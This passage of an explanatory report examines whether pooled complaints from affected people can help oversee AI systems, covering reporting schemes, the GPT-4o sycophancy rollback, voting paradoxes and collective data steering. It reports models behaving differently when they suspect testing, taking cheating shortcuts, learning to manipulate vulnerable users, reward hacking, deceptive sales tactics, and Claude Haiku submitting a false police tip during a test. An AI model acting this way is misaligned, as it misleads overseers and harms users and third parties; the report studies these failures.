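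Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking at changes over time, because a constant bias affects earlier and later figures equally. If older applicants have always complained twice as readily as others, a rise in their share of reports from 36 to 50 per cent after a software update still needs an explanation. The cause might be the update, or a newspaper article about age bias that encouraged more of them to complain. Coordinated false reports, which a later section discusses, could have the same effect.

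### Reporting systems launched in 2026

In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public AIR mechanism for an AI system in mainstream use. Several reporting systems that launched that year could provide some parts of such a mechanism.

FLARE-AI, released on 1 July, lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Its creators, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, want one report to reach every organisation that needs it, because a flaw in one company's model may also affect others (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). At launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to the project, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* that many flaws have probably gone unreported for lack of a formal structure. FLARE-AI's reports use a standard,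 machine-readable format, which would make them easier to pool.

In March, the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch opened its *AI Harms Register* (2026), which invites people to report harm they have experienced from AI in workplaces, government services, businesses and health care. Such a broad register may uncover problems nobody was looking for. But to compare groups, the campaigners would need many reports about the same system and to know who else had used it or been subject to it.

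The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. It began enforcing the AI Act with national authorities on 2 August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It now takes Article 85 complaints through an online form, but only about systems that it alone supervises, according to the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. An applicant rejected by ordinary hiring software would therefore probably have to go to a national authority. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that complaints made through the form are not anonymous, which may deter people who fear retaliation.

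Companies also have to report some incidents themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Act sets similar duties for high-risk systems. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that these reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. California's law on frontier AI covers only a few developers and the most serious events. A company may comply with either law without finding out that its software rejects too many older applicants.

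## Could collective objections serve as an oversight signal?

A developer that receives pooled reports has to decide how much to rely on them. It could treat them as suggestions for its engineers, or as one of its main ways of finding out whether a deployed system behaves as it should. The argument for relying on them heavily has five premises:

1. Affected people notice failures that the developer's tests miss.
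2. Pooling makes their reports reliable enough to act on.
3. The cost of handling reports stays manageable as more people use the system.
4. Developers can trace objections to behaviour they can change.
5. The reports stay informative once developers begin to act on them.

If one of these is false, the reports may still be useful, but the developer cannot safely depend on them.

### Failures that tests miss

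Before releasing a model, developers give it invented tasks and check what it does. They learn little from this if the model behaves differently in real use, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months.

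A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. At Anthropic, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored them. By these scores, awareness of a test affected a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But as cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic has said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

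*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The results are very tentative, according to peralice, who tested only the change of wording that seemed most likely to be revealing.

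OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions.

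Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so the developer needs evidence from real use. Some of that evidence is already in the developer's logs. Complaints can add facts missing from the logs, because a patient knows which drug she takes and a job applicant knows he has no six-year gap in his work history.

Evaluation awareness is a problem with large general-purpose models. Simple software that ranks CVs doesn't detect that it is being tested, but its test results can still mislead if the supplier used CVs from people unlike the current applicants. Dai and colleagues point out that people in aviation and medicine have long used reports to find problems they might otherwise have missed.

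### Failures that nobody can report

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks a chatbot to draft a contract, and it includes a clause that no court in the country would enforce. The contract reads well, so the owner may rate it highly. The owner will discover the mistake only if there is a dispute, perhaps five years later, after the developer has replaced the model. A lawyer would have noticed it at once, but the owner used the chatbot to avoid paying one. The hospital doctors who reported errors by AI scribes, by contrast, already knew the correct doses.

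Some failures harm people other than the user. A user may be delighted with a chatbot that encourages their delusion, while their partner is frightened. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest that a reporting mechanism could accept reports from users' friends and families, such as a report that a chatbot has been telling someone's partner they are a "chosen one". This only helps people who know that a chatbot is involved. If an employer asks a chatbot about a job candidate and it makes a false accusation, the candidate may never find out.

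In July 2026 an AI model harmed, or could have harmed, people who did not know it was involved. Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder that included a form for tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

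The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective read it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

No reporting system would have caught this sooner, because the test had no human user, the victim's family could not see the tip, and a detective who had read it would have had no obvious reason to suspect AI. Although this happened during a test at Anthropic rather than in a customer product, an agent working for a customer could make the same mistake on the same form. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

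Affected people notice failures that tests miss, but only if they can recognise the harm and connect it to an AI system. So a developer that hears no objections cannot conclude that its system is safe.

### Handling a hundred thousand reports

Pooling complaints helps to separate a pattern from chance if the analyst can put a limit on how much more readily one group complains than another. It does not remove a bias that most people share. Suppose users prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one 55 per cent of the time. Ten ratings would probably not reveal this preference, while ten million would measure it very precisely, and a developer that took the ratings as a measure of quality would wrongly conclude with confidence that the flattering answers were better. Pooled reports are often reliable enough to justify an investigation, but they can seldom take its place.

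Investigations cost money. Suppose people have a billion conversations a week with a chatbot and report one in 10,000, so the developer receives 100,000 reports a week. If each report takes ten minutes to read, the developer needs about 417 full-time reviewers, or more than 4,000 if use grows tenfold.

The developer could read a random sample instead. A sample of 1,000 would show how common a complaint is to within about three percentage points, however many reports arrive. But if only 20 of the 100,000 reports concern a particular dangerous fault, the chance that the sample includes any of them is 18 per cent.

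Language models can help by reading every report and grouping the ones that seem to describe the same problem, so the 20 reports might appear together. Dai and colleagues cite recent methods for doing this and note that older, simpler text analysis has also worked.

AI could also help to investigate complaints. If 20 older applicants complained about hiring software, an agent could resubmit each CV with only the school-leaving year changed and compare the scores. This might show in an afternoon whether age had affected the scores. But the agent would need access to the software, which the supplier has and a charity usually doesn't.

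A model that sorts complaints about itself, or about a closely related model, may overlook its own faults. For example, a sycophantic model might dismiss a user's complaint about a flattering reply. A model might also discard complaints that are badly written or in a language it handles poorly. The developer can check for these errors by having people read a random sample of the discarded complaints. If the model discards 90,000 complaints and reviewers find three valid ones in a sample of 300, it has probably discarded about 900 valid complaints, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 200 to 2,600.

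With AI help, a large developer can probably afford to read all the reports it receives. Finding and fixing the causes is more expensive, but that cost depends on how many different faults the system has, which need not grow as fast as the number of users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it pleased people at the expense of truth or their interests. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Dai and colleagues, it also encouraged some people to stop taking their medication.

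OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving the model's memory of users and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI was therefore not certain how much the thumbs signal contributed, though it thought the signal had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

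Before release, the update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reaction over the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

People soon posted examples on social media. Some had noticed that the model had become worse at calculations in their own field, and others showed it endorsing the idea that the Earth is flat. OpenAI watched the early feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

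In its first account, OpenAI thanks "everyone who's spoken up about this", but it doesn't explain how much weight it gave public complaints relative to its internal data. Dai and colleagues suspect the complaints mattered a great deal. They argue that likes and reposts pooled the complaints informally by showing that many people had met the same problem and agreed it was serious. Their conjecture fits the speed of the reversal.

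OpenAI could also act quickly because the fault had appeared with an update on a known date and the company still had the earlier version. Engineers could remove the fault by restoring that version, even before they knew which change in the update had caused it.

Other complaints from that spring were harder to resolve. Relatives of some ChatGPT users described "spiritual delusions" that had developed over weeks of conversation. Many of these cases had begun before the update, so withdrawing it could not have solved the problem. Dai and colleagues add that the stories appeared mostly on Reddit and in magazines, where readers saw them as individual tragedies rather than evidence of a pattern.

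Tracing is also difficult when several organisations share responsibility for a system. Workday argues that employers configure its hiring software differently. If so, a complaint to Workday might concern an employer's settings. Engineers can reproduce a chatbot's error much more easily if the report includes the conversation. In general, developers can expect to trace sudden faults that follow an update, but will struggle with harms that build up slowly or depend on how a customer uses the product.

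### An alarm, a test or a reward

ChatGPT's users gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that probably made the model worse, but they also posted complaints that helped to get it withdrawn. Users rate a single answer moments after reading it, and any flattery in that answer is directed at them. By the time they post a complaint, they have often used the model for days, compared it with the previous version or seen other people's examples. OpenAI fed the ratings into training as a numerical reward signal, whereas people at the company had to interpret the complaints before changing anything.

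A developer can use objections as an alarm, a test or a reward signal. If they are an alarm, a rise in complaints starts an investigation, and the developer changes the system only if investigators find a fault. If they are a test, the developer uses complaints to help decide whether to release a new version. For example, it might try the version on a few thousand people and withhold it if they complain more than users of the old one. If they are a reward signal, the developer uses complaints directly in training.

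Collective objections are more likely to give misleading results as a reward signal than as an alarm, because of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government tries to use it for control. The usual modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 1,000 people a month and one in five complains, which makes 200 complaints. One change to the software would correct a quarter of the errors, leaving 750 wrongful rejections and 150 complaints. Another would wrongly reject 1,200 people but send each of them a warm and plausible explanation, after which only one in twenty would complain, making 60 complaints. Judged by complaints alone, the second change is much better, although it wrongly rejects 450 more people a month than the first.

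If the supplier uses complaints only as an alarm, it has no particular reason to choose the warm letters. Because nobody has selected the software for drawing few complaints, a rise in complaints probably still means that something has gone wrong. The alarm can also fail, for instance if an embarrassed company makes its complaint form hard to find, but an investigator reads the files before anyone changes the software.

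Complaints become a less reliable measure when the supplier uses them to choose between versions. A 5 per cent chance that a bad version passes by luck may be acceptable once, but if the supplier tries 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The supplier could instead turn old complaints into a fixed set of test cases and require every new version to handle them correctly. This catches known faults that return, though a version may learn to handle those cases and still fail on similar ones.

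Training on a reward signal makes thousands of small adjustments to the software, each of which seems to raise the score. If warmer letters reduce complaints more easily than better decisions do, training will shift the software towards writing warmer letters without anyone intending it.

OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a reward in training and as one of the measures in its trial with users. A model whose training rewarded pleasing people in the moment will usually please them in a short trial too, so the trial was poorly suited to finding the fault. The public complaints could reveal it because OpenAI had not trained the model to reduce them. A developer that wants a reliable warning should therefore keep at least one source of objections out of training.

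OpenAI drew a partly similar lesson. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when trials with users look good, and to consider letting volunteers test some models earlier. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people can remain satisfied for years with an adviser who flatters them.

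### Training on user feedback

Researchers had found signs of the problem before 2025. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised language models against a score that imitated a more trusted one. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimisation the trusted score fell while the imitation kept rising. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

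The most worrying of the earlier experiments trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that the models learned to manipulate these users. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer looking at average behaviour would have had little chance of noticing. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

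*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a "love" reaction, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial with users, love reactions rose by 28 per cent. The researchers also encountered reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, and had to balance the rewards carefully. Their results suggest that user feedback can be one part of training. But the rise in love reactions shows success only on the measure they were optimising, and GPT-4o's trial had also shown that people liked the model.

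In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales experiment, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The experiments measured approval rather than complaints, but a model could keep complaints low in the same way it won approval, by misleading people.

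A written objection contains more information than a click, but it may not be a safer basis for training. In a related study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched records of real conversations for replies in which users expressed dissatisfaction. They then trained models on what the users wanted as well as on the fact that they were unhappy. This helped with short questions written for a benchmark but not with longer, more complex ones.

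These experiments support using objections as an alarm far more than as a reward. A developer can still train a model on what it learns from objections. For example, if an investigator confirms that the software misread a date, engineers can add the corrected case to the training data. The model then learns from the correct reading and is not rewarded for making the applicant less likely to complain.

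### Compared with AI judges

Research on scalable oversight has mostly focused on using AI to help people judge other AI. One method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models argue for different answers, and a person who could not have worked out the answer alone decides which case is stronger. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one.

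Another method is to train a model as a critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's critics caught more errors in code than paid human reviewers, but also reported errors that did not exist. Developers now also commonly use AI monitors that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it causes harm.

These methods can catch several failures that complaints miss. A critic with legal knowledge could have found the unenforceable clause before the business owner signed the contract. A monitor could have stopped the false murder tip before Claude submitted it. Both can work before anyone is harmed, and a developer can apply them to every output, including those given to people who would never complain.

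The main limitation of monitors and critics is that they can judge only from the information they receive. A monitor can check whether a medical note matches the recorded conversation, but the patient may know that the recording missed part of what she said. If CV software dropped the line showing that an applicant has held the required licence for ten years, a critic reading the rejection letter cannot know about the licence.

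AI judges may also share the faults of the models they judge, and some are losing access to the evidence they need. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties of frontier models that make monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

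Hospitals can use objections to check the AI judges. Suppose a monitor approves 99 per cent of a scribe's notes, and patients then report serious mistakes in notes that it approved. The hospital has learned that the monitor is missing something, which it could not have learned from the monitor's own results. If instead the monitor flags many notes for patients at one clinic and nobody there has complained, the hospital should find out whether the monitor is wrong or the patients don't know how to report mistakes.

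### More users or more capable models

Objections scale with the number of users, at least for faults people can see. Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation in a million and one affected person in a hundred reports it. With 10 million conversations a week, the developer would receive one report every ten weeks and would probably dismiss it. With a billion, it would receive ten a week. But the number of people harmed also rises a hundredfold, so the developer can find rare faults this way only after they have affected many people.

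Objections scale much less well with model capability. A person can easily object when a chatbot gets a sum wrong, but less easily when the flaw is in a long legal argument or a 50,000-line program. More capable models can also explain their mistakes more convincingly. As agents do more work unsupervised, more of their actions will, like the Philadelphia tip, happen with no user watching.

People can recognise some harms however capable the system is. A claimant whose benefit stops knows that the money has not arrived, even if the model that stopped it weighs thousands of factors. In robodebt, people could tell that they had never earned the income Centrelink attributed to them. Objections should therefore remain useful where decisions noticeably affect people's money, housing, health care or work, although it may become harder to work out what the system did wrong.

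AI assistants might help people notice problems they would otherwise miss. A rejected applicant could give an assistant the job advertisement, the CV and the employer's explanation, and ask whether they are consistent. The owner of the small firm could ask a second chatbot to check the contract drafted by the first. Objections would then improve somewhat as AI improves, but if the second chatbot comes from the same developer or was trained on much the same data, it may approve a bad clause that the first one wrote.

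## Who speaks for the affected, and how a channel can be manipulated

A union official, a lead plaintiff and a survey researcher can each claim to speak for thousands of people affected by an AI system, but on different grounds.

Staff authorise a union to speak for them by electing it, and they can vote it out. In the United States, a union that wins a majority speaks for everyone in the group it bargains for, including those who voted against it, and must treat them all fairly. In a class action, the judge who certifies the class appoints its representative. A survey sample represents a population by resembling it in age, income and other traits, although nobody chose its members as spokespeople.

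| Channel | Did the affected people choose it? | Did a public body approve it? | Does it resemble them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Yes, the staff did | In part: a labour board can certify the vote | It covers staff, not customers |
| Class action | Only the named plaintiffs chose the lawyers | Yes, a judge | The plaintiffs' claims must be typical, but they are not a random sample |
| Ombudsperson | No | Yes, parliament or government | No |
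| Pooled reports | No | Usually not | Only if all groups report equally readily |
| Public survey | No | Usually not | Roughly, if the sample is good |

Organizations that pool complaints have the weakest claim to represent anyone. A charity with 500 complaints may be able to show that hiring software is biased, but it cannot say that rejected applicants want the software scrapped, because they never asked it to speak for them.

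### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

These differences matter most when affected people disagree. On 7 August 2025, less than four months after withdrawing GPT-4o's sycophantic update, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o."

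The reprieve lasted six months. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that newer models offered similar warmth and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because free users could not.

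The campaigners were a smaller group still. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. Of the posts that made an explicit demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42 per cent for access to the model, and only 1 per cent for compensation or similar redress. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini and has not yet checked how it classified the demands against human judgement, so the percentages are approximate.

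*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that people protested because they had built their work around the model or had become attached to it. Losing the choice of model turned these grievances into a protest about fairness. But a model's design can produce that attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, the campaign was partly evidence of the problem its opponents were worried about. The campaigners may still have been right about their own lives. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users would grieve its loss.

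Other people sued over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to them or their children. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a claim by a man with bipolar disorder. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and the plaintiffs speak for themselves and their families.

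As a compromise, OpenAI had let ChatGPT switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. It confirmed this in September 2025. About a fifth of the posts that made demands objected to this kind of intervention.

The campaign has continued since the model was retired. In October 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, described a new proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. Some users still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for software developers, but that access ends on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

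### Numbers, severity or rights

If the number of people decided the matter, 100,000 daily users would outweigh a few dozen plaintiffs, and the hundreds of millions who had stopped using the model might outweigh both. But that would give one person's brief disappointment the same weight as another's death. Judging by severity avoids this problem, but somebody has to establish that the model caused the harm, and people on both sides describe their losses as grave. Legal rights are a clearer basis, though the law is slow to recognise new kinds of loss. The plaintiffs rely on negligence law, whereas users generally have no right to a particular version of a product.

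Suppose a company replaces 60 night-shift call-centre staff with a chatbot, and the staff want it removed. The company's 100,000 customers now wait one minute for an answer instead of twenty, and 500 of them are deaf and could not use the telephone line. The customers would outvote the staff, as customers nearly always would, because a service has more customers than staff. But each member of staff has far more to lose than any customer. Labour law would let a union bargain at least over the effects of the job losses, and disability law may entitle the deaf customers to a service they can use.

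It seems most defensible to treat rights as limits that no majority can remove, then to prioritise severe and irreversible harm, and to decide by the number of people on each side only when the remaining options affect people to a similar degree. In the call centre, this would rule out simply returning to a telephone-only line and would require the company to deal with the job losses before counting the minutes saved.

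### Why a vote may not settle it

Even among people with similar stakes, there may be no option that a majority wants. For example, if users vote on whether to keep a model unchanged, keep it with safeguards, or retire it, none of the three may get a majority.

| Group | Share | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted users | 40% | Keep | Safeguards | Retire |
| Worried users | 30% | Safeguards | Retire | Keep |
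| Users who dislike half-measures | 30% | Retire | Keep | Safeguards |

Keeping the model unchanged beats adding safeguards by 70 to 30, adding safeguards beats retiring the model by 70 to 30, and retiring the model beats keeping it unchanged by 60 to 40. Whatever the company does, a majority would prefer something else. If the company holds a vote between two options and then a second vote between the winner and the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

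The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent collective ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options without regard to a third, and not letting one person dictate the result.

Developers face this problem when they train a model on many people's preferences, because training has to combine them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose how to combine preferences, whom to ask and what to ask them. One of their proposals is to combine people's rankings with an explicit voting rule before training. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang compare methods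 by how far their results can fall short of the highest achievable average satisfaction. In the worst case, the standard methods fall further short than a method that looks for a mixture of answers no rival could beat in a majority vote.

In the example, that mixture would be 40 per cent keep, 20 per cent safeguards and 40 per cent retire. A chatbot that answers a disputed question thousands of times a day can vary its answers in those proportions. A company can't retire a model 40 per cent of the time, though it could offer different versions to different users.

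### Asking people in advance

Anthropic and OpenAI have both consulted the public about how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) started from Anthropic's practice of training models to follow a "constitution", a written list of principles. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI and were broadly representative in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed principles on Polis, an online platform, and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they judged unusable, leaving 275 statements.

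Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement that 86 per cent of both groups support scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. A statement with 99 per cent support in the large group and 60 per cent in the small one has the same overall support, but scores only 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

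About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. A model trained on the public's constitution performed about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle.

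*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, since a large group cannot outvote a small one, but it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If the software identifies two groups, a view held by 3 per cent of people has almost no effect on the score.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) drew on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They ranked four answers to each of several contentious prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed with it most over political and sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting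 proposals and rejected or postponed others. It acknowledged that it had not shown participants the final proposals, and that a largely automated process might not seem legitimate.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) was a follow-up that tried to record why people preferred an answer. It contains about 15,000 criteria that the participants rated or wrote for 986 prompts. In a test with 982 people, the answer that scored higher on these criteria was the one a person preferred a little over 60 per cent of the time; chance would give 50 per cent. The full collection keeps criteria that contradict one another, while a shorter version keeps up to four compatible ones per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues admit that the shorter version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives.

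Surveys like these can influence a model before it harms anyone, and they reach contented people, who seldom write to a developer. But they cover only the questions the developer thinks to ask. OpenAI's participants could rank answers, but nobody asked them whether the company should withdraw a model. Surveys can also miss small groups. If 0.1 per cent of users depend on GPT-4o, a random sample of 1,000 users will include one of them on average, with a 37 per cent chance of including none.

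People who object after a system's release have lived with it, and they can raise any issue. Dai and colleagues add an argument from democratic theory that consent has to continue for as long as someone governs, so people need a way to withdraw it. But objections cannot replace a survey, because the developer has to choose a default behaviour before anyone can complain about it.

### How a small group can steer a model

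People can also influence a model without persuading its developer, by coordinating the data they supply to it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical group of freelancers who want a platform's software to recognise a certain skill. They all put the same unusual mark in their CVs and label those CVs with the skill. The software learns to associate the two, and then assigns the skill to anyone who uses the mark.

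For software that makes the best possible predictions from its data, the success rate S is at least

S ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) ÷ α

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the mark. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that other data indicates a different label. If one ordinary CV in 1,000 contains the mark, a group with 1 per cent of the data will succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. A small group can succeed because the software learns what the mark means mainly from CVs that contain it, and the group supplied most of those.

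The researchers tested this on nearly 30,000 real CVs, training a language model more than 2,000 times to identify ten computing skills. They marked the group's CVs with a rare dash after every twentieth word. When the group controlled both text and labels, it succeeded consistently with under 0.5 per cent of the training data, fewer than 125 CVs. When it controlled only the text, it needed about a tenth of the CVs that already had the target skill, and could not reliably make that skill the model's top prediction. Better-trained models were easier to steer. In 2024, Hardt and colleagues corrected only the part of the theory that deals with software that predicts imperfectly.

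Making software ignore information is harder than teaching it a new response. Suppose older applicants want hiring software to disregard the year they left school, and knowing the year changes the software's predictions by five percentage points on average. Under the theory, to be sure of 90 per cent success, they would need to control half the training data, including the recorded outcomes, which employers decide.

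Olson's free-rider problem also arises here, though Hardt and colleagues show how a group might overcome it. If the burden of joining equals a fifth of the full benefit and outsiders receive half of whatever the group achieves, joining is worthwhile once the success rate exceeds 40 per cent. A group large enough to exceed that rate would attract members by itself.

Later research suggests that the effect extends beyond CVs. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, found that fans who controlled less than 0.01 per cent of a music service's playlist data could get a song recommended up to 40 times as often as equally common songs by placing it carefully in their playlists. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) examines groups that act at the same time. Their success depends on their sizes and on how far their aims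 agree. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers firms that train models with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit the influence of any one person's data. A firm that adopts it to protect its users may also make it harder for them to influence the model by acting together.

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", but acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model through its training data. The method is the same whatever the group wants, so skilled freelancers could use the mark to correct software that overlooks them, and unskilled ones could use it to get work they cannot do. An engineer who found the mark in the data could not tell which purpose it served. A group that uses the mark, unlike one that files a complaint, also gives the platform no demand to answer, so the tactic is closer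 to algorithmic resistance than to contestation.

### False reports and safeguards

A hostile group can manipulate a complaints channel more simply, by lying. Suppose a charity has 500 reports about hiring software, and 100 of them come from older applicants. That is 20 per cent, the same as their share of all applicants, so there is no sign of bias. A rival supplier then submits 100 invented reports from older applicants. Older applicants now account for a third of reports, 1.67 times their share of applicants. Even if the charity allows for older people being 1.2 times as likely as average to report, it will conclude that the software harms them at least 1.39 times as often as average.

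Coordination alone does not prove that reports are false. Unions coordinate their members when they tell them how to complain, and people also coordinate through hashtags. Some people posting under #keep4o objected to others dismissing the campaigners as fake accounts or spam.

Identity checks stop one person from filing a hundred reports, but they don't prevent real people from lying, and they may deter honest people who fear an employer or a government. The charity collecting the reports needs to know that each one comes from a real applicant, but not who that applicant is. An employer could include a random single-use code in every rejection email, and the charity could verify the code without learning the applicant's name. This would work only if the employer cooperated and could not trace the codes back to applicants.

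Random sampling prevents a campaign from choosing who is asked to respond. If the charity contacts 1,000 people chosen at random from the employer's list of rejected applicants, the rival's invented applicants will not be included because they are not on the list. If real applicants who have joined a campaign make up 1 per cent of the list, about ten will be in the sample. The charity should keep the open channel as well, because a sample can miss rare harms.

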